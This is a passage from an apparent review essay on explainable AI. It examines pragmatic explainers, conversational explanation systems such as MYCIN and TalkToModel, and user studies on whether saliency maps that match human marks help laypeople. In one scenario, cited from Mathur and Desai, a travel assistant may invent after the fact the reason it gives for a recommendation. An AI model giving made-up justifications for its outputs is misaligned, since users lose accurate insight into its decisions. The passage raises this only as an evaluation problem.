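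But the formulas don't require the speaker to tell the truth. If only the thatch had mattered, the false answer that both thatch and drought were needed would lead Bob to the same choice as the true one, so it would be just as useful to him. Jacovi and Goldberg's explainer, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, also improves people's decisions with false explanations. Harding and colleagues also assume that the speaker knows exactly what caused the outcome, but methods for explaining neural networks often give conflicting accounts of the cause. An explainer of AI decisions therefore needs a separate test of faithfulness.

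The philosopher Michael Strevens would object to the whole approach. His book *Depth* (2008) treats an explanation as a set of causal facts in the world, and what people say as an attempt to convey some of those facts. He compares a philosopher who studies how scientists communicate explanations to an astronomer who studies atmospheric distortion to see the stars more clearly. On this view, the causes of a classifier's decision explain it whether or not anyone understands them.

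Potochnik replies with the example of vampire bats, which share food selectively with members of their group. A biologist interested in natural selection might explain that bats that share get food in return when their own hunt fails. A biologist interested in how the trait spreads would want to hear about genes or learning. Both are asking why the bats share selectively instead of not at all, but they need different explanations. Potochnik argues that combining the two would misrepresent what the trait depends on. That seems too strong, since an explanation can contain irrelevant details without being false. The review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects instead that the explanations scientists actually give, which Strevens says he wants to describe, are acts of communication.

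Strevens is right that a listener's interests can't change what caused a decision, and Potochnik agrees. But for a neural network, the complete causal account is usually a list of weights and calculations, which is available but no use to a layperson. Someone still has to choose which part to tell them, and the causal facts alone don't determine that choice.

### A speaker trained to help its listener

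*Aligning Explanations with Human Communication* applies rational speech act models to image classifiers. The speaker is a network that receives the classifier's internal representation of a photograph and sends a few claims about it, such as that the bird has black wings. The listener can't see the photograph and must name the classifier's prediction, so its accuracy is a CSR. During training, the speaker learns to prefer messages with a higher value of

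$$\text{fidelity}(m, x) + \alpha\, P_L(\hat{y} \mid m),$$

where fidelity measures how many of the claims are true of the image $x$, and $P_L(\hat{y} \mid m)$ is the probability that the listener gives to the classifier's prediction. A literal speaker has $\alpha = 0$ and gets no credit for helping the listener. A pragmatic speaker has $\alpha = 0.2$. The table compares them with V-IP, an earlier method that picks informative claims one at a time.

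| Images | Possible predictions | Claims per message | Literal | V-IP | Pragmatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 6 | 13.5% | 26.2% | 52.8% |
| Everyday objects | 300 | 12 | 33.7% | 51.1% | 67.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 4 | 84.6% | not tested | 98.7% |

Adding the listener to the objective made a large difference, but V-IP did better when messages were long enough. The method can learn from a real listener's choices. In these experiments, however, the listener was a network that had learned from the speaker's messages, so the two could have developed a private code. The pragmatic speaker's claims about X-rays were also less accurate than the literal speaker's.

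A more basic problem is that fidelity compares the claims with the image rather than with what the classifier used. For the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, the speaker could truthfully describe the animal's ears and muzzle, and the listener would correctly guess "wolf". *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication* acknowledges this and suggests measuring fidelity against features that matter to the classifier.

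The speaker could also adapt its vocabulary. For X-rays, the experimenters added lay descriptions to the list of clinical findings and simulated a "doctor" who preferred the clinical terms and a "patient" who preferred the lay ones. The speaker shifted towards each listener's preferred terms, and the listeners were no less accurate. But the patient was only a network that preferred certain words, so this doesn't show that real patients would understand more.

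Forty people recruited online acted as listeners for the bird photographs. They first studied five species and passed short quizzes, then identified each bird from six claims without seeing a picture. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The experimenters adapted one speaker to use only claims about the head, colours and patterns, because they thought people might find bills, tails and shapes harder to judge. Overall, people did better with the pragmatic speakers, and best with the adapted one, but the results varied by species.

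| Bird | Literal | Pragmatic | Pragmatic, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| American goldfinch | 6% | 52% | 79% |
| Wilson's warbler | 44% | 60% | 36% |

The machine listener identified every goldfinch from the unadapted speaker's messages, but people identified only 52%. Goldfinches and Wilson's warblers are both yellow, and the unadapted speaker didn't mention the goldfinch's black wings or forehead. The adapted speaker did, but it left out the bill of Wilson's warbler, which people seem to have needed. So an explainer that adapts its messages to a guess about the listener can do worse than one that doesn't.

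The paper concludes that when machine listeners are accurate, people will be too. The study can't establish this, because the experimenters chose species that the machine listeners already identified well. It also tested whether people could recognise a bird from a description, not whether they learned anything about the classifier.

### What developers write for patients

People who build AI systems may find it just as hard to judge what a listener needs. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, studied 194 graduate students in a course on software engineering and machine learning, where most students had already worked or interned in the field. The students wrote explanations for a hypothetical device that nurses or volunteers would use to screen people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The task included giving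 general information about the device and explaining an individual result.

In the first of two experiments, 98% of the individual explanations included an image with highlighted regions, often with no advice on how to read it. One participant printed the importance scores for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. The researchers judged 88% of the solutions likely to be inscrutable to anyone without machine learning expertise, and almost all likely to be incomprehensible to their intended users. In the second experiment, students' grades depended on whether they followed a policy that required plain language. They met more of its requirements, but the explanations were hardly any easier to understand.

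No patients or nurses read the explanations, so the study doesn't show how many of them would have been confused. Nahar and colleagues had interviewed patients and medical professionals beforehand, and two raters agreed closely on a sample of 40 solutions. But the researchers acknowledge that they may have been more critical than ordinary users. Some failures are hard to dispute, such as the list of pixel scores. It is less clear whether a highlighted scan and a paragraph of slightly technical text would confuse a patient.

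One of the few explanations they praised reported a serious condition on the patient's scan, described what it could lead to and strongly recommended seeing a specialist. That may be exactly what a patient needs to decide what to do next. But it explains the disease, not why the model reached its diagnosis, so it would not help a patient who suspected the device was wrong.

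## The view that explaining is a two-way exchange

Some researchers treat explaining as something two parties do together, and think that testing a single message misses most of it because the recipient can't ask questions. The experimenters who left the birds' bills out of their descriptions misjudged what people could use, and people trying to recognise a Wilson's warbler couldn't ask what the bill looked like, as they would have in conversation.

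### Asking a program why

MYCIN, a 1970s program, helped doctors identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose a drug. It applied if-then rules from medical experts and asked the doctor for the facts it needed. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes what happened when a doctor responded to one of these questions by typing WHY.

In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor typed WHY, the program replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category. It listed three facts it had already established, then the rule it was trying to apply: given those facts, an infection from outside the hospital would be strong evidence for a particular family of bacteria. When the doctor typed WHY again, it replied that the category would be used to identify the organism. The doctor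 could also type HOW to find out where a fact had come from. For one laboratory result, the reply was "You said so", with the number of the question the doctor had answered.

MYCIN kept a tree of its goals and the rules it had tried for each. The WHY command moved up the tree to the goal behind a question, and the HOW command moved down to the evidence. The replies were English translations of the rules the program had used, so they were faithful, which is very hard to guarantee for a neural network. However, the rules didn't include the medical reasons behind them. When MYCIN's developers reused these explanations in a program for teaching students, they were surprised by how little the explanations achieved.

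Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, objected that the expert systems of their day couldn't take part in a dialogue. Users couldn't get a clearer version of an explanation they had misunderstood, or ask a follow-up question that depended on it. Moore and Swartout's system kept a record of how it had built each explanation, including its goal and the assumptions behind it.

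Moore and Paris's *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (1991) illustrates this with a program that advises programmers on style. The program recommends replacing one command, SETQ, with another, SETF. To persuade the user, it appeals to the goal of making the code easier to maintain, and mentions only the difference relevant to that goal, which is that SETF can also assign values to "generalized variables". Its record of what this user knows doesn't include that term, so it adds a definition, "a storage location that can be named by any access function". A user who doesn't know what an access function is still won't understand. But the program has recorded its assumptions about the user and the other strategies it could have chosen, so it can try again, perhaps with an analogy. Because it can repair its explanations, it needs only a rough idea of the user to begin with.

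### Building understanding together

A research group at the universities of Bielefeld and Paderborn treats explaining as a social practice. Central to its account is co-construction, in which the explainer and recipient work out together, turn by turn, both what needs explaining and an understanding of it. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) builds on this account.

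The group objects that most work in explainable AI treats the recipient as passive, as if accurate information were enough for understanding. It also finds the usual view of the social process too narrow, because researchers who adapt explanations to people tend to rely on a fixed profile, such as the person's role or expertise, and ignore how understanding changes during the conversation. Third, it objects that researchers assess understanding as if there were only one kind. In the group's example, an algorithm advises a job seeker to take an unusual combination of courses. The job seeker may want reasons so they can challenge the advice, or help with the next step. After hearing more about jobs in health services, they may want to know something else.

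In a conversation, the explainer has to monitor, by looking for evidence of what the recipient has understood, and scaffold, by giving help that takes the recipient slightly beyond what they could manage alone. At turn $t$, the recipient has some understanding $C_t$, which the explainer can't observe. The explainer estimates it as $M_t$ from the recipient's questions, replies and hesitations. The explainer also has a goal $G_t$, which is what the recipient should come to understand, and chooses the next turn to reduce the difference between $G_t$ and $M_t$.

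Suppose someone looking at the film-review heatmap asks why "waste" is so dark. The explainer now has reason to think this reader doesn't know what the shades mean, and should explain them first. The reader's reply again changes the explainer's estimate of what the reader knows. It may also change the goal of the explanation, for example if the reader turns out to care only about whether to trust the label.

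Monitoring seems to matter when people work together. Clark and Krych found that pairs who could not monitor each other at all made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. But their task was not explanation, and the social-practice account is a framework, not an experimental result. It leaves open how to infer $M_t$ and measure its distance from $G_t$, which is the hard part of building or scoring such a system.

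Co-construction can't extend to everything, either. Explainer and recipient can settle which question to discuss, but not which words drove the classifier's decision.

### Knowing that and knowing how

Buschmeier and colleagues take up the complaint about kinds of understanding. They distinguish comprehension, or knowing that something is the case, from enabledness, or knowing how to do something. Each can be shallow or deep. For the film-review classifier, the four combinations might look like this:

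| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Knowing that "waste" counted against this film | Knowing that "waste" counts against a film even when the reviewer is describing a different one |
| Enabledness | Predicting the label of a nearly identical review | Predicting the labels of unfamiliar reviews, including the ones the classifier gets wrong |

A person can have either comprehension or enabledness without the other. Native English speakers know when to use "I am reading" instead of "I read", though many couldn't state the rule, and learners who can state it may still get it wrong in conversation. Buschmeier and colleagues think such cases are limited, because deep understanding of either kind usually requires some of the other. They also concede that comprehension can only be observed through what a person does, so no test can measure it in isolation.

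Forward and counterfactual simulation both test whether a person can predict decisions, which is a form of enabledness. Buschmeier and colleagues describe how a rejected loan applicant might gain this ability from a bank's website that shows what would have led to a different decision. By asking about income, loan amount and repayment period, the applicant learns that small changes to several of them may work better than a large change to one. With practice, the applicant can predict the outcome of a change and look for a loan they could get. But they must already know how to ask such questions and interpret the answers. The applicant does all the work of reaching an understanding, whereas a co-constructive system would share it.

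### Rules for an explanatory dialogue

Formal protocols set out which moves each party may make and which moves may follow each one. In Walton's (2011) *A dialogue system specification for explanation*, a dialogue succeeds when the explainer has transferred their understanding to the recipient. The parties check this by switching to an examination dialogue, which tests the recipient's understanding.

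Arioua and Croitoru (2015), in *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues*, turn an earlier version of Walton's system into a more flexible protocol. The explainer asserts something that both parties accept, and the recipient asks for an explanation. The explainer attempts one or admits that they can't give one. The recipient then says that they understand or names the part that is still unclear, and either party can return to an earlier point.

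The protocol keeps a store, $U$, of what the recipient doesn't yet understand. The recipient adds $p$ to the store by asking for an explanation of it, $U \leftarrow U \cup \{p\}$, and removes it by reporting that they understand it, $U \leftarrow U \setminus \{p\}$. The explainer may not use anything in the store to explain something else, which rules out circular explanations. Suppose the recipient asks why the classifier treats "waste" as negative, and the explainer replies that the word appears in negative reviews. If the recipient then asks what makes those reviews negative, the explainer can't answer that they contain "waste".

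A dialogue counts as successful if the store is empty at the end. Arioua and Croitoru prove that every dialogue ends if each statement has a finite number of explanations and each explanation is finite. They accept that an empty store doesn't guarantee understanding. For simplicity, they also don't allow recipients to take back a report that they understood, which excludes the common case where someone realizes later that they hadn't.

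Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, derived a protocol from 398 explanation dialogues, including journalists' interviews, chatbot transcripts and Supreme Court transcripts. People switched from explanation to argument and back when the recipient disputed a claim. The protocol closely matched 101 further dialogues between people and a simulated agent, which is good evidence that it describes how people talk. But a dialogue can fit the protocol and still leave the recipient confused, because the protocol allows it to end straight after an explanation, with no sign that the recipient followed it.

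Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025), in *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, distinguish three requests that can sound alike. People who accept a claim but don't know why it is true want an explanation, people who doubt it want a justification, and people who don't know a term want a clarification. Their protocol is for medical experts, but the distinction matters at least as much for laypeople. Someone who asks "Why is this review negative?" could want to know why the classifier chose that label, or could doubt that the label is right. A good argument that the reviewer disliked the film would address only the doubt.

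The following invented exchange about the film review combines moves from these protocols. The last column shows what the reader has asked about but not yet said they understand.

| Move | What happens | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | The explainer reports that the classifier called the review negative. | Nothing |
| Request for an explanation | The reader asks why. | The label |
| Attempt | The explainer replies that "waste" had the highest saliency. | The label |
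| Request for clarification | The reader asks what saliency means. | The label, "saliency" |
| Repair | The explainer says that deleting "waste" would change the score more than deleting any other word. | The label, "saliency" |
| Acknowledgement | The reader now understands the term. | The label |
| Follow-up question | The reader asks if the review would be positive without "waste". | The label, the effect of deleting "waste" |
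| Attempt | The explainer runs the classifier without the word and reports that the label is still negative. | The label, the effect of deleting "waste" |
| Acknowledgement | The reader says that everything is clear. | Nothing |
| Examination | The explainer asks what would happen if the complaint about the first fifteen minutes went too. | Depends on the answer |

Under Arioua and Croitoru's rule, the dialogue succeeds once the reader says everything is clear. The reader may still have a false idea of how the classifier works, which only the examination could reveal. In that case, the store would be empty because the reader didn't know there was anything left to ask.

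### From a question to a computed answer

The explainer had to run the classifier again to answer the follow-up question. A conversational explainer, a system that answers a user's successive questions about a model's decisions, therefore needs a way to turn ordinary sentences into calculations. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents such a system for classifiers that use tables of data, such as patients' ages and glucose levels.

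A language model translates the user's question into a small programming language. Its operations include selecting a group, changing a feature, making predictions and ranking features by importance. The system runs the operations and inserts the results into prewritten sentences. Three questions about a model that predicts diabetes show how this works:

| Question | Operations | Result |
|---|---|---|
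| What does the model predict for patients over 30, and what if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10? | Select patients over 30, predict, add 10 to BMI, predict again | Diabetes for 53.2%, rising to 69.9% |
| How important is BMI for this group? | Select patients over 30, rank BMI | Average rank of 2.86 out of 8 features |
| Which two features matter more for "these people"? | Reuse the last selection, list the top two features | Glucose and a family-history score |

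The system interprets "these people" as the last group the user selected. It tracks selections and operations, but not what the user has understood. The exchange is two-way because the user can steer it, but the system does no monitoring in the social-practice account's sense.

Translation can easily go wrong. To keep the language model from producing a command that doesn't exist, the system sets the probability of every ungrammatical continuation to zero. This guarantees that the command will run, but not that it is the one the user meant. On reworded questions about three datasets, the best translator produced exactly the right command between 63.5% and 76.8% of the time. When a question needed a combination of operations missing from the training examples, the range was only 24.1% to 51.2%. Newer language models would presumably do much better, since these were small by current standards.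 The replies restate which group and which change they refer to, so an attentive user can catch a misreading. MYCIN likewise restated each WHY before answering it.

If the user asks which features mattered, the system has to choose an explainer. It runs four versions of LIME and one of KernelSHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the features, and keeps the explanation that scores best on a test of faithfulness. The test adds small random changes to the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves:

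$$\text{Faith} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m_k)\big|.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted probability for patient $x$, $\epsilon_n$ is random noise, and $m_k$ restricts the noise to the top $k$ features. $K$ is half the number of features, rounded down. Suppose $K$ is 2 and one explanation ranks glucose first and BMI second. If noise in glucose changes the prediction by 0.20 on average, and noise in both changes it by 0.25, the explanation scores 0.45. Another explanation ranks age first and glucose second. If its corresponding changes are 0.05 and 0.21, it scores 0.26. The system would keep the explanation that ranks glucose first. It is the most faithful of the five candidates by this test, but all five could still be poor.

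Slack and colleagues use prewritten sentences in TalkToModel because a language model writing freely might make things up. Moore and Paris were also concerned with faithfulness, but they had rejected prewritten text because it can stop matching a program that changes. TalkToModel mostly avoids this problem by computing the content anew for each reply.

Its programming language can express 30 of 31 typical questions from a list that other researchers compiled. The list came from interviews with designers of AI products, so it is less clear how well the system covers a layperson's questions.

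### What to measure in a dialogue

Evaluators can look at what recipients know afterwards, what they can do, what happened in the conversation, or what they thought of it, but each measure is incomplete.

| Measure | How to obtain it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Ask recipients to summarise the explanation or answer questions about it | Whether they can use what they repeat |
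| Later performance | Ask them to predict new decisions without help | Whether they can say why they are right, and which turn helped |
| Acts and turns | Count questions, acknowledgements, repairs and arguments | Whether a follow-up question shows interest or confusion |
| Self-report | Ask for ratings of understanding, confidence or ease | Misunderstandings that recipients aren't aware of |

Buschmeier and colleagues distinguish claiming to understand from demonstrating it. The distinction helps in reading a transcript, where "I see" only claims understanding but a follow-up question demonstrates it if the question makes sense only to someone who understood the last answer. They cite a study in which supervisors watched how dental students moved to look into a patient's mouth. Some students said they understood a procedure when their movements suggested otherwise.

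Later performance is probably the most informative of the four for a layperson who has to deal with the model again, provided that they take the test without the conversational explainer. When Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a dashboard, participants could use the system while answering, so their accuracy measures how well they found information, not what they had learned.

In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) argue that evaluators should judge the whole sequence of turns instead of one output. They offer scenarios rather than an experiment. In one, a tutoring program gives a student the same correct explanation of an algebra problem for the third time. She is misreading which term to isolate, and the explanation doesn't address that. This scenario strongly supports their view because each repetition might score well on its own, and the fault appears only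 in the sequence.

Another scenario supports this view less well. A 72-year-old woman asks a health app why it flagged her symptoms as concerning, and gets a list of blood pressure averages and percentages. She reads it twice, gives up and doesn't mention it to her doctor. Mathur and Desai blame the app for not adapting to her confusion, but testing that single reply on people her age would probably have revealed the problem too.

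They also describe a travel assistant that recommends a destination and says it did so because the user had mentioned travelling with a child. The user is satisfied, but can't tell whether the child affected the recommendation or the assistant made up the reason afterwards. The conversation could score very well on responsiveness and user satisfaction even if the assistant invented the reason.

Mathur and Desai leave open how to evaluate a sequence of turns, which is difficult in practice because each conversation will contain a different explanation. With a heatmap, an experimenter can show the same one to a hundred people. If people do well on average after talking to a system, the system as a whole has probably helped, but the experimenter can't tell from this which turns were responsible. To find out, the experimenter would have to vary one turn and hold the rest of the conversation fixed,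 which would take away much of the recipient's freedom to steer it.

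## Does overlap with human marks predict help to the recipient?

If an overlap score measures communication, people should learn more from maps that match human marks than from maps that don't.

### Judging a classifier's label

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 320 laypeople online. About half worked on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and the rest on Stanford Dogs, which has 120 breeds. Each participant saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence, and judged whether the label was right. One group received nothing else, and each of the other groups received one further aid.

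Two of the aids were heatmaps that explained the classifier. Grad-CAM uses gradients from a late layer of the network and shades a fairly broad area. Extremal Perturbation searches for the small region that gives the highest confidence in the label. Another group saw the three training images with the predicted label that were most similar to the input image, as measured by the classifier.

The last aid was a control map from the program that ignores the classifier and highlights the most prominent object. If this map helps people as much as Grad-CAM does, Grad-CAM's benefit can hardly come from what it shows about the classifier.

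The table gives the percentage of labels that each group judged correctly.

| Aid | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Confidence and control map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and three nearest images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

These figures are weaker than they look, because someone who answered "no" every time would have been right about 67% of the time, which is better than any group managed on the dogs. The classifier was right about only 150 of the 450 photographs in each collection. It had mislabelled another 150, and the experimenters had subtly altered the last 150 to make it fail.

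On ImageNet, the three heatmaps did not differ significantly from one another, so Grad-CAM was no more useful than a map that ignored the classifier. People did significantly better with the nearest images than with either of those two. On the dog images, people did significantly worse with the nearest images or Extremal Perturbation than with confidence alone.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that heatmaps often cover the main object whether the label is right or wrong. In one example, a classifier labeled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. A heatmap that shades the bird doesn't expose the mistake, but photographs of lorikeets do, because they show a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks. Photographs help less with dogs, since two breeds can look so alike that photographs of the wrong breed make the label more convincing.

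The heatmaps looked better when the experimenters dropped the altered photographs and reweighted the rest to match how often each kind of case occurs. On ImageNet, an automatic rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence score reached 84.8%, and the best heatmap group reached 88.8%. But all three heatmap groups beat the automatic rule by roughly 6 to 8 points, including the group whose control map contained no information about the classifier. The control map therefore gave people about half or more of the best heatmap's improvement over the confidence score. On the dogs, only the group with the nearest images beat the automatic rule, by 82.9% to 81.1%.

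Eleven machine-learning researchers also did the ImageNet task. The six shown nearest images were right 76.7% of the time, and the five shown Grad-CAM heatmaps 68.0%. The groups are too small to say much about the size of the gap, but expertise doesn't seem to have made the heatmaps as helpful as the nearest images.

### How closely overlap tracked accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues then computed three overlap scores for the Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation maps: the pointing game, IoU and weakly supervised localisation. They checked whether people judged labels more accurately on photographs whose maps scored higher. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15 respectively. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both collections, they were between −0.12 and 0.07.

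A correlation of 0.22 means overlap accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy between photographs. People often gave the right answer even when the map barely overlapped the object, presumably because they could see the object for themselves.

The true relationship may be somewhat stronger than the measured one, because the accuracy for each ImageNet photograph with a given aid is an average of about two answers. About 32 people used each aid, and each judged 30 of the 450 photographs. If the photographs' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points around an average of 80%, averaging two answers would shrink a true correlation of 0.35 to about 0.22. Even 0.35 would be weak, though, and this noise wouldn't reduce a strong relationship to the near-zero correlations found in the other three combinations.

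A bigger limitation is that the calculation covers only photographs with correct labels, where the right answer is always "yes". Anything that makes a label more convincing therefore raises accuracy, even if it would make a wrong label just as convincing. This gave overlap its best chance of predicting accuracy, because the calculation leaves out every case where a persuasive map could do harm. The small positive correlations on ImageNet may reflect how persuasive the maps were rather than how informative they were.

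The correlations also compare photographs within a single explainer, but researchers more often use overlap to choose between explainers. Two explainers are too few to test whether those with higher average overlap help people more.

### What readers take from a map

The relationship may be weak partly because people don't take from a map what the explainer put into it. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, includes a 2018 experiment that tested this for photographs. The experimenters trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a word written on it as a caption. For one network the caption always named the object, and for another it was unreliable. To find out which cue a network relied on, the experimenters removed the captions and measured how far its accuracy fell. For cabs, every network relied on the picture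 more than on the caption.

Fifty online workers then looked at pictures with their saliency maps, four at a time, and rated how important the picture and the caption had been to the network. They identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

It is unclear how much of this was the readers' fault. The experiment used two kinds of saliency map, and whenever one led people to the right answer, the other failed to, so at least some of the maps may have been misleading. Even with a perfectly faithful map, a reader would have to compare a large, moderately bright area with a small, very bright one, which is hard to do by eye. An overlap score doesn't measure whether people can make this comparison.

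For text, Schuff and colleagues removed this ambiguity by telling people that the colour *was* the importance. They ran three studies, two with random colours (one in English, one in German) and one in English with colours from integrated gradients. Word length distorted the ratings, and it was the only factor apart from colour that affected them in all three studies. In the first English study, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell.

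Jacovi and colleagues found the same effect of word length in sentences from Wikipedia. They also found that the effect of a neighbouring word depends on whether the two words belong to the same phrase. With random colours, a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important, whereas a dark neighbour from outside the phrase could make a word seem less important. When the colours came from a real explainer, the neighbour on the right within a phrase mattered instead, so a designer can't remove the distortion with one fixed correction.

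Colour still had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people roughly understood these heatmaps. But two heatmaps with identical overlap scores can give people different impressions, depending on which words are long and which are next to each other.

Schuff and colleagues suspect that people rated emotionally charged words higher partly because they replaced the question of which words mattered to the model with the easier question of which words would matter to them. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7, explaining that they weren't sure why a full stop would be important.

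### Comparing the map with one's own

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) turns this tendency into a mathematical theory. It proposes that people start by assuming the classifier will decide as they would. When they see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn for each possible label, and shift their belief towards the label whose map looks more similar.

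Let $x$ be the image, $c$ a label and $e$ the map that the reader sees. Bayes' rule gives the reader's belief about which label the classifier chose:

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}.$$

$P(c \mid x)$ is what the reader expected before seeing the map. The other term depends on how similar the map is to $e^P$, the map that people would draw for label $c$:

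$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\big[-\lambda\,(1 - \text{sim}(e, e^P))\big], \qquad \text{sim}(e, e^P) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\, e^P_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e^P_i)^2}}.$$

The sums run over the pixels. The cosine similarity is 1 when the two maps have the same pattern and 0 when they highlight entirely different pixels. The exponential form comes from research on how people generalise from one thing to another. $\lambda$ sets how quickly a map's influence falls as its similarity decreases, and is the only number the researchers fitted to the data.

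With two possible labels, the reader's update depends only on the difference between the two similarities. Suppose a reader sees a husky in the snow and thinks there is an 80% chance that the classifier labeled it "husky" and a 20% chance that it labeled it "wolf". The map highlights the snow. Its similarity to the map the reader would draw is 0.2 for "husky" and 0.5 for "wolf". If $\lambda$ is 5, the odds of "wolf" rise by a factor of $e^{5 \times 0.3} \approx 4.5$, and the reader's belief in "wolf" goes from 20% to about 53%.

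To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs, 59 of which the classifier had mislabelled. Participants guessed whether the classifier had given each photograph its true label or a plausible alternative. Forty-one people guessed without maps, and their answers supplied the prior beliefs, while 46 guessed with maps. Two further groups, of 65 and 72 people, drew the regions they thought mattered for the true label and for the alternative.

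Without maps, people predicted 73% of the time that the classifier would choose the true label, as they would if they assumed that it saw what they saw. Maps made their predictions more accurate by 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong, and less accurate by about 3 points when the classifier was right.

The data supported all six hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance. The theory predicted people's answers better than their prior beliefs alone did. It also did better than two variants, one that added up the differences between pixels and one in which greater similarity did not always strengthen belief. Across the photographs, the theory's predictions correlated with people's performance at 0.86. This analysis was not part of the registered plan, and it makes comparing maps look somewhat more predictive than it is, because the theory also uses prior beliefs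 measured on the same photographs. But the theory also predicted the cases where a map made people perform worse, which happened on 33 of the 89 photographs.

The result partly supports overlap scores. When maps mark each pixel or word only as highlighted or not, cosine similarity is the square root of precision times recall. The heatmap that highlighted three of the five words in "what a waste of time" plus one other word scores $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.60} \approx 0.67$, almost exactly its token F1. Yang and colleagues' similarity is therefore very nearly an ordinary overlap score, and it does predict what people conclude from a map.

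Overlap predicts what the recipient will believe, but that belief may be false. A map that looks like the recipient's own marks for "husky" makes them more confident that the classifier chose "husky", whether or not it did. Also, an ordinary overlap score uses the marks for only one label. If people would mark the head for either of two dog breeds, a map of the head can score very well without helping them tell which breed the classifier chose.

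### Training a model to produce human-like maps

If matching human marks made a map more informative about the model, training a model to produce matching maps should change what it relies on. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* with pictures of clothing pasted onto photographic backgrounds. They gave the classifier a shortcut, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually corresponded to the type of clothing, and tried several ways of training it to use the clothing instead.

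Some of these methods penalised the classifier when its map put weight outside the clothing, or pushed the map towards an outline of the clothing. Another trained the classifier on both the original pictures and versions showing only the clothing.

Acting on the map raised the share of its weight that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points once the shortcut stopped working. Training on the clothing alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and made the classifier rely more on the clothing, but it improved the maps less. This training worked best when the shortcut was separate from the clothing, and a colour cast over the whole picture was much harder to remove.

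In one case, a combination of methods made the classifier more accurate and less dependent on the coloured square, and its maps highlighted the clothing more. But the maps became less faithful, as measured by altering parts of the picture and observing how the output changed. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the training shifted the maps towards the clothing more than it shifted the classifier. Someone who trusted those maps would underestimate how much the classifier still relied on the square.

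The study used artificial pictures and object outlines, and no people took part, so it isn't direct evidence about laypeople. It does show that a large gain in overlap can come with little change in the model. Sun first reported a similar conflict for text in 2024, a trade-off between agreement with annotators and comprehensiveness. A faithfulness score is not a safe substitute for overlap either. In another of Sun's studies, highlights that scored well on faithfulness were not necessarily good indicators of whether a language model had used the text supplied to it.

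### Human maps against machine maps

The most direct way to test whether human-like maps help people is to show them maps made by humans. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, did this for questions about short passages. They first asked people to answer questions and highlight the words that explained their answers. They also used integrated gradients and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network, to produce maps for a language model's answers. The machine maps had little in common with the human ones, averaging only 22% to 24% of full weight on the words that people had highlighted.

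Each new participant then judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with one kind of highlighting. The experimenters told everyone that the answers and the highlights came from an AI. People found the human highlights clearly more helpful, by 1.2 points on a five-point scale compared with integrated gradients. They also judged answers faster with the human highlights, but no more accurately.

| Highlighting | Answers judged correctly |
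|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 80.8% |
| None | 79.2% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.5% |
| Human | 71.9% |
| Only the answer itself | 71.7% |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant. Each group had only 15 or 16 people, and Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to detect the modest effects typical of such experiments. It can't rule out that human highlights help a little, or that they do harm. The answers that went with the human highlights also came from people, so the wrong ones may have been harder to spot than the language model's mistakes.

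Across the groups that saw explanations, participants who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to judge the answers *less* accurately (a correlation of −0.26), as did those who trusted the AI more (−0.38). Some of this is due to the design, because half the answers were wrong, which gave suspicious participants an advantage. Participants accepted 48% of the wrong answers.

Pafla and colleagues suspect that people approve of a map when it highlights what they would have highlighted, and they admit to having done the same when they inspected the machine maps. They call this explanation confirmation bias. Yang and colleagues describe the same comparison. The bias would explain why human highlights were popular without being useful. The time saved could still be a benefit if the answers are nearly always right, but if they are often wrong, it may just mean that people checked less carefully.

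### Where saliency maps do help

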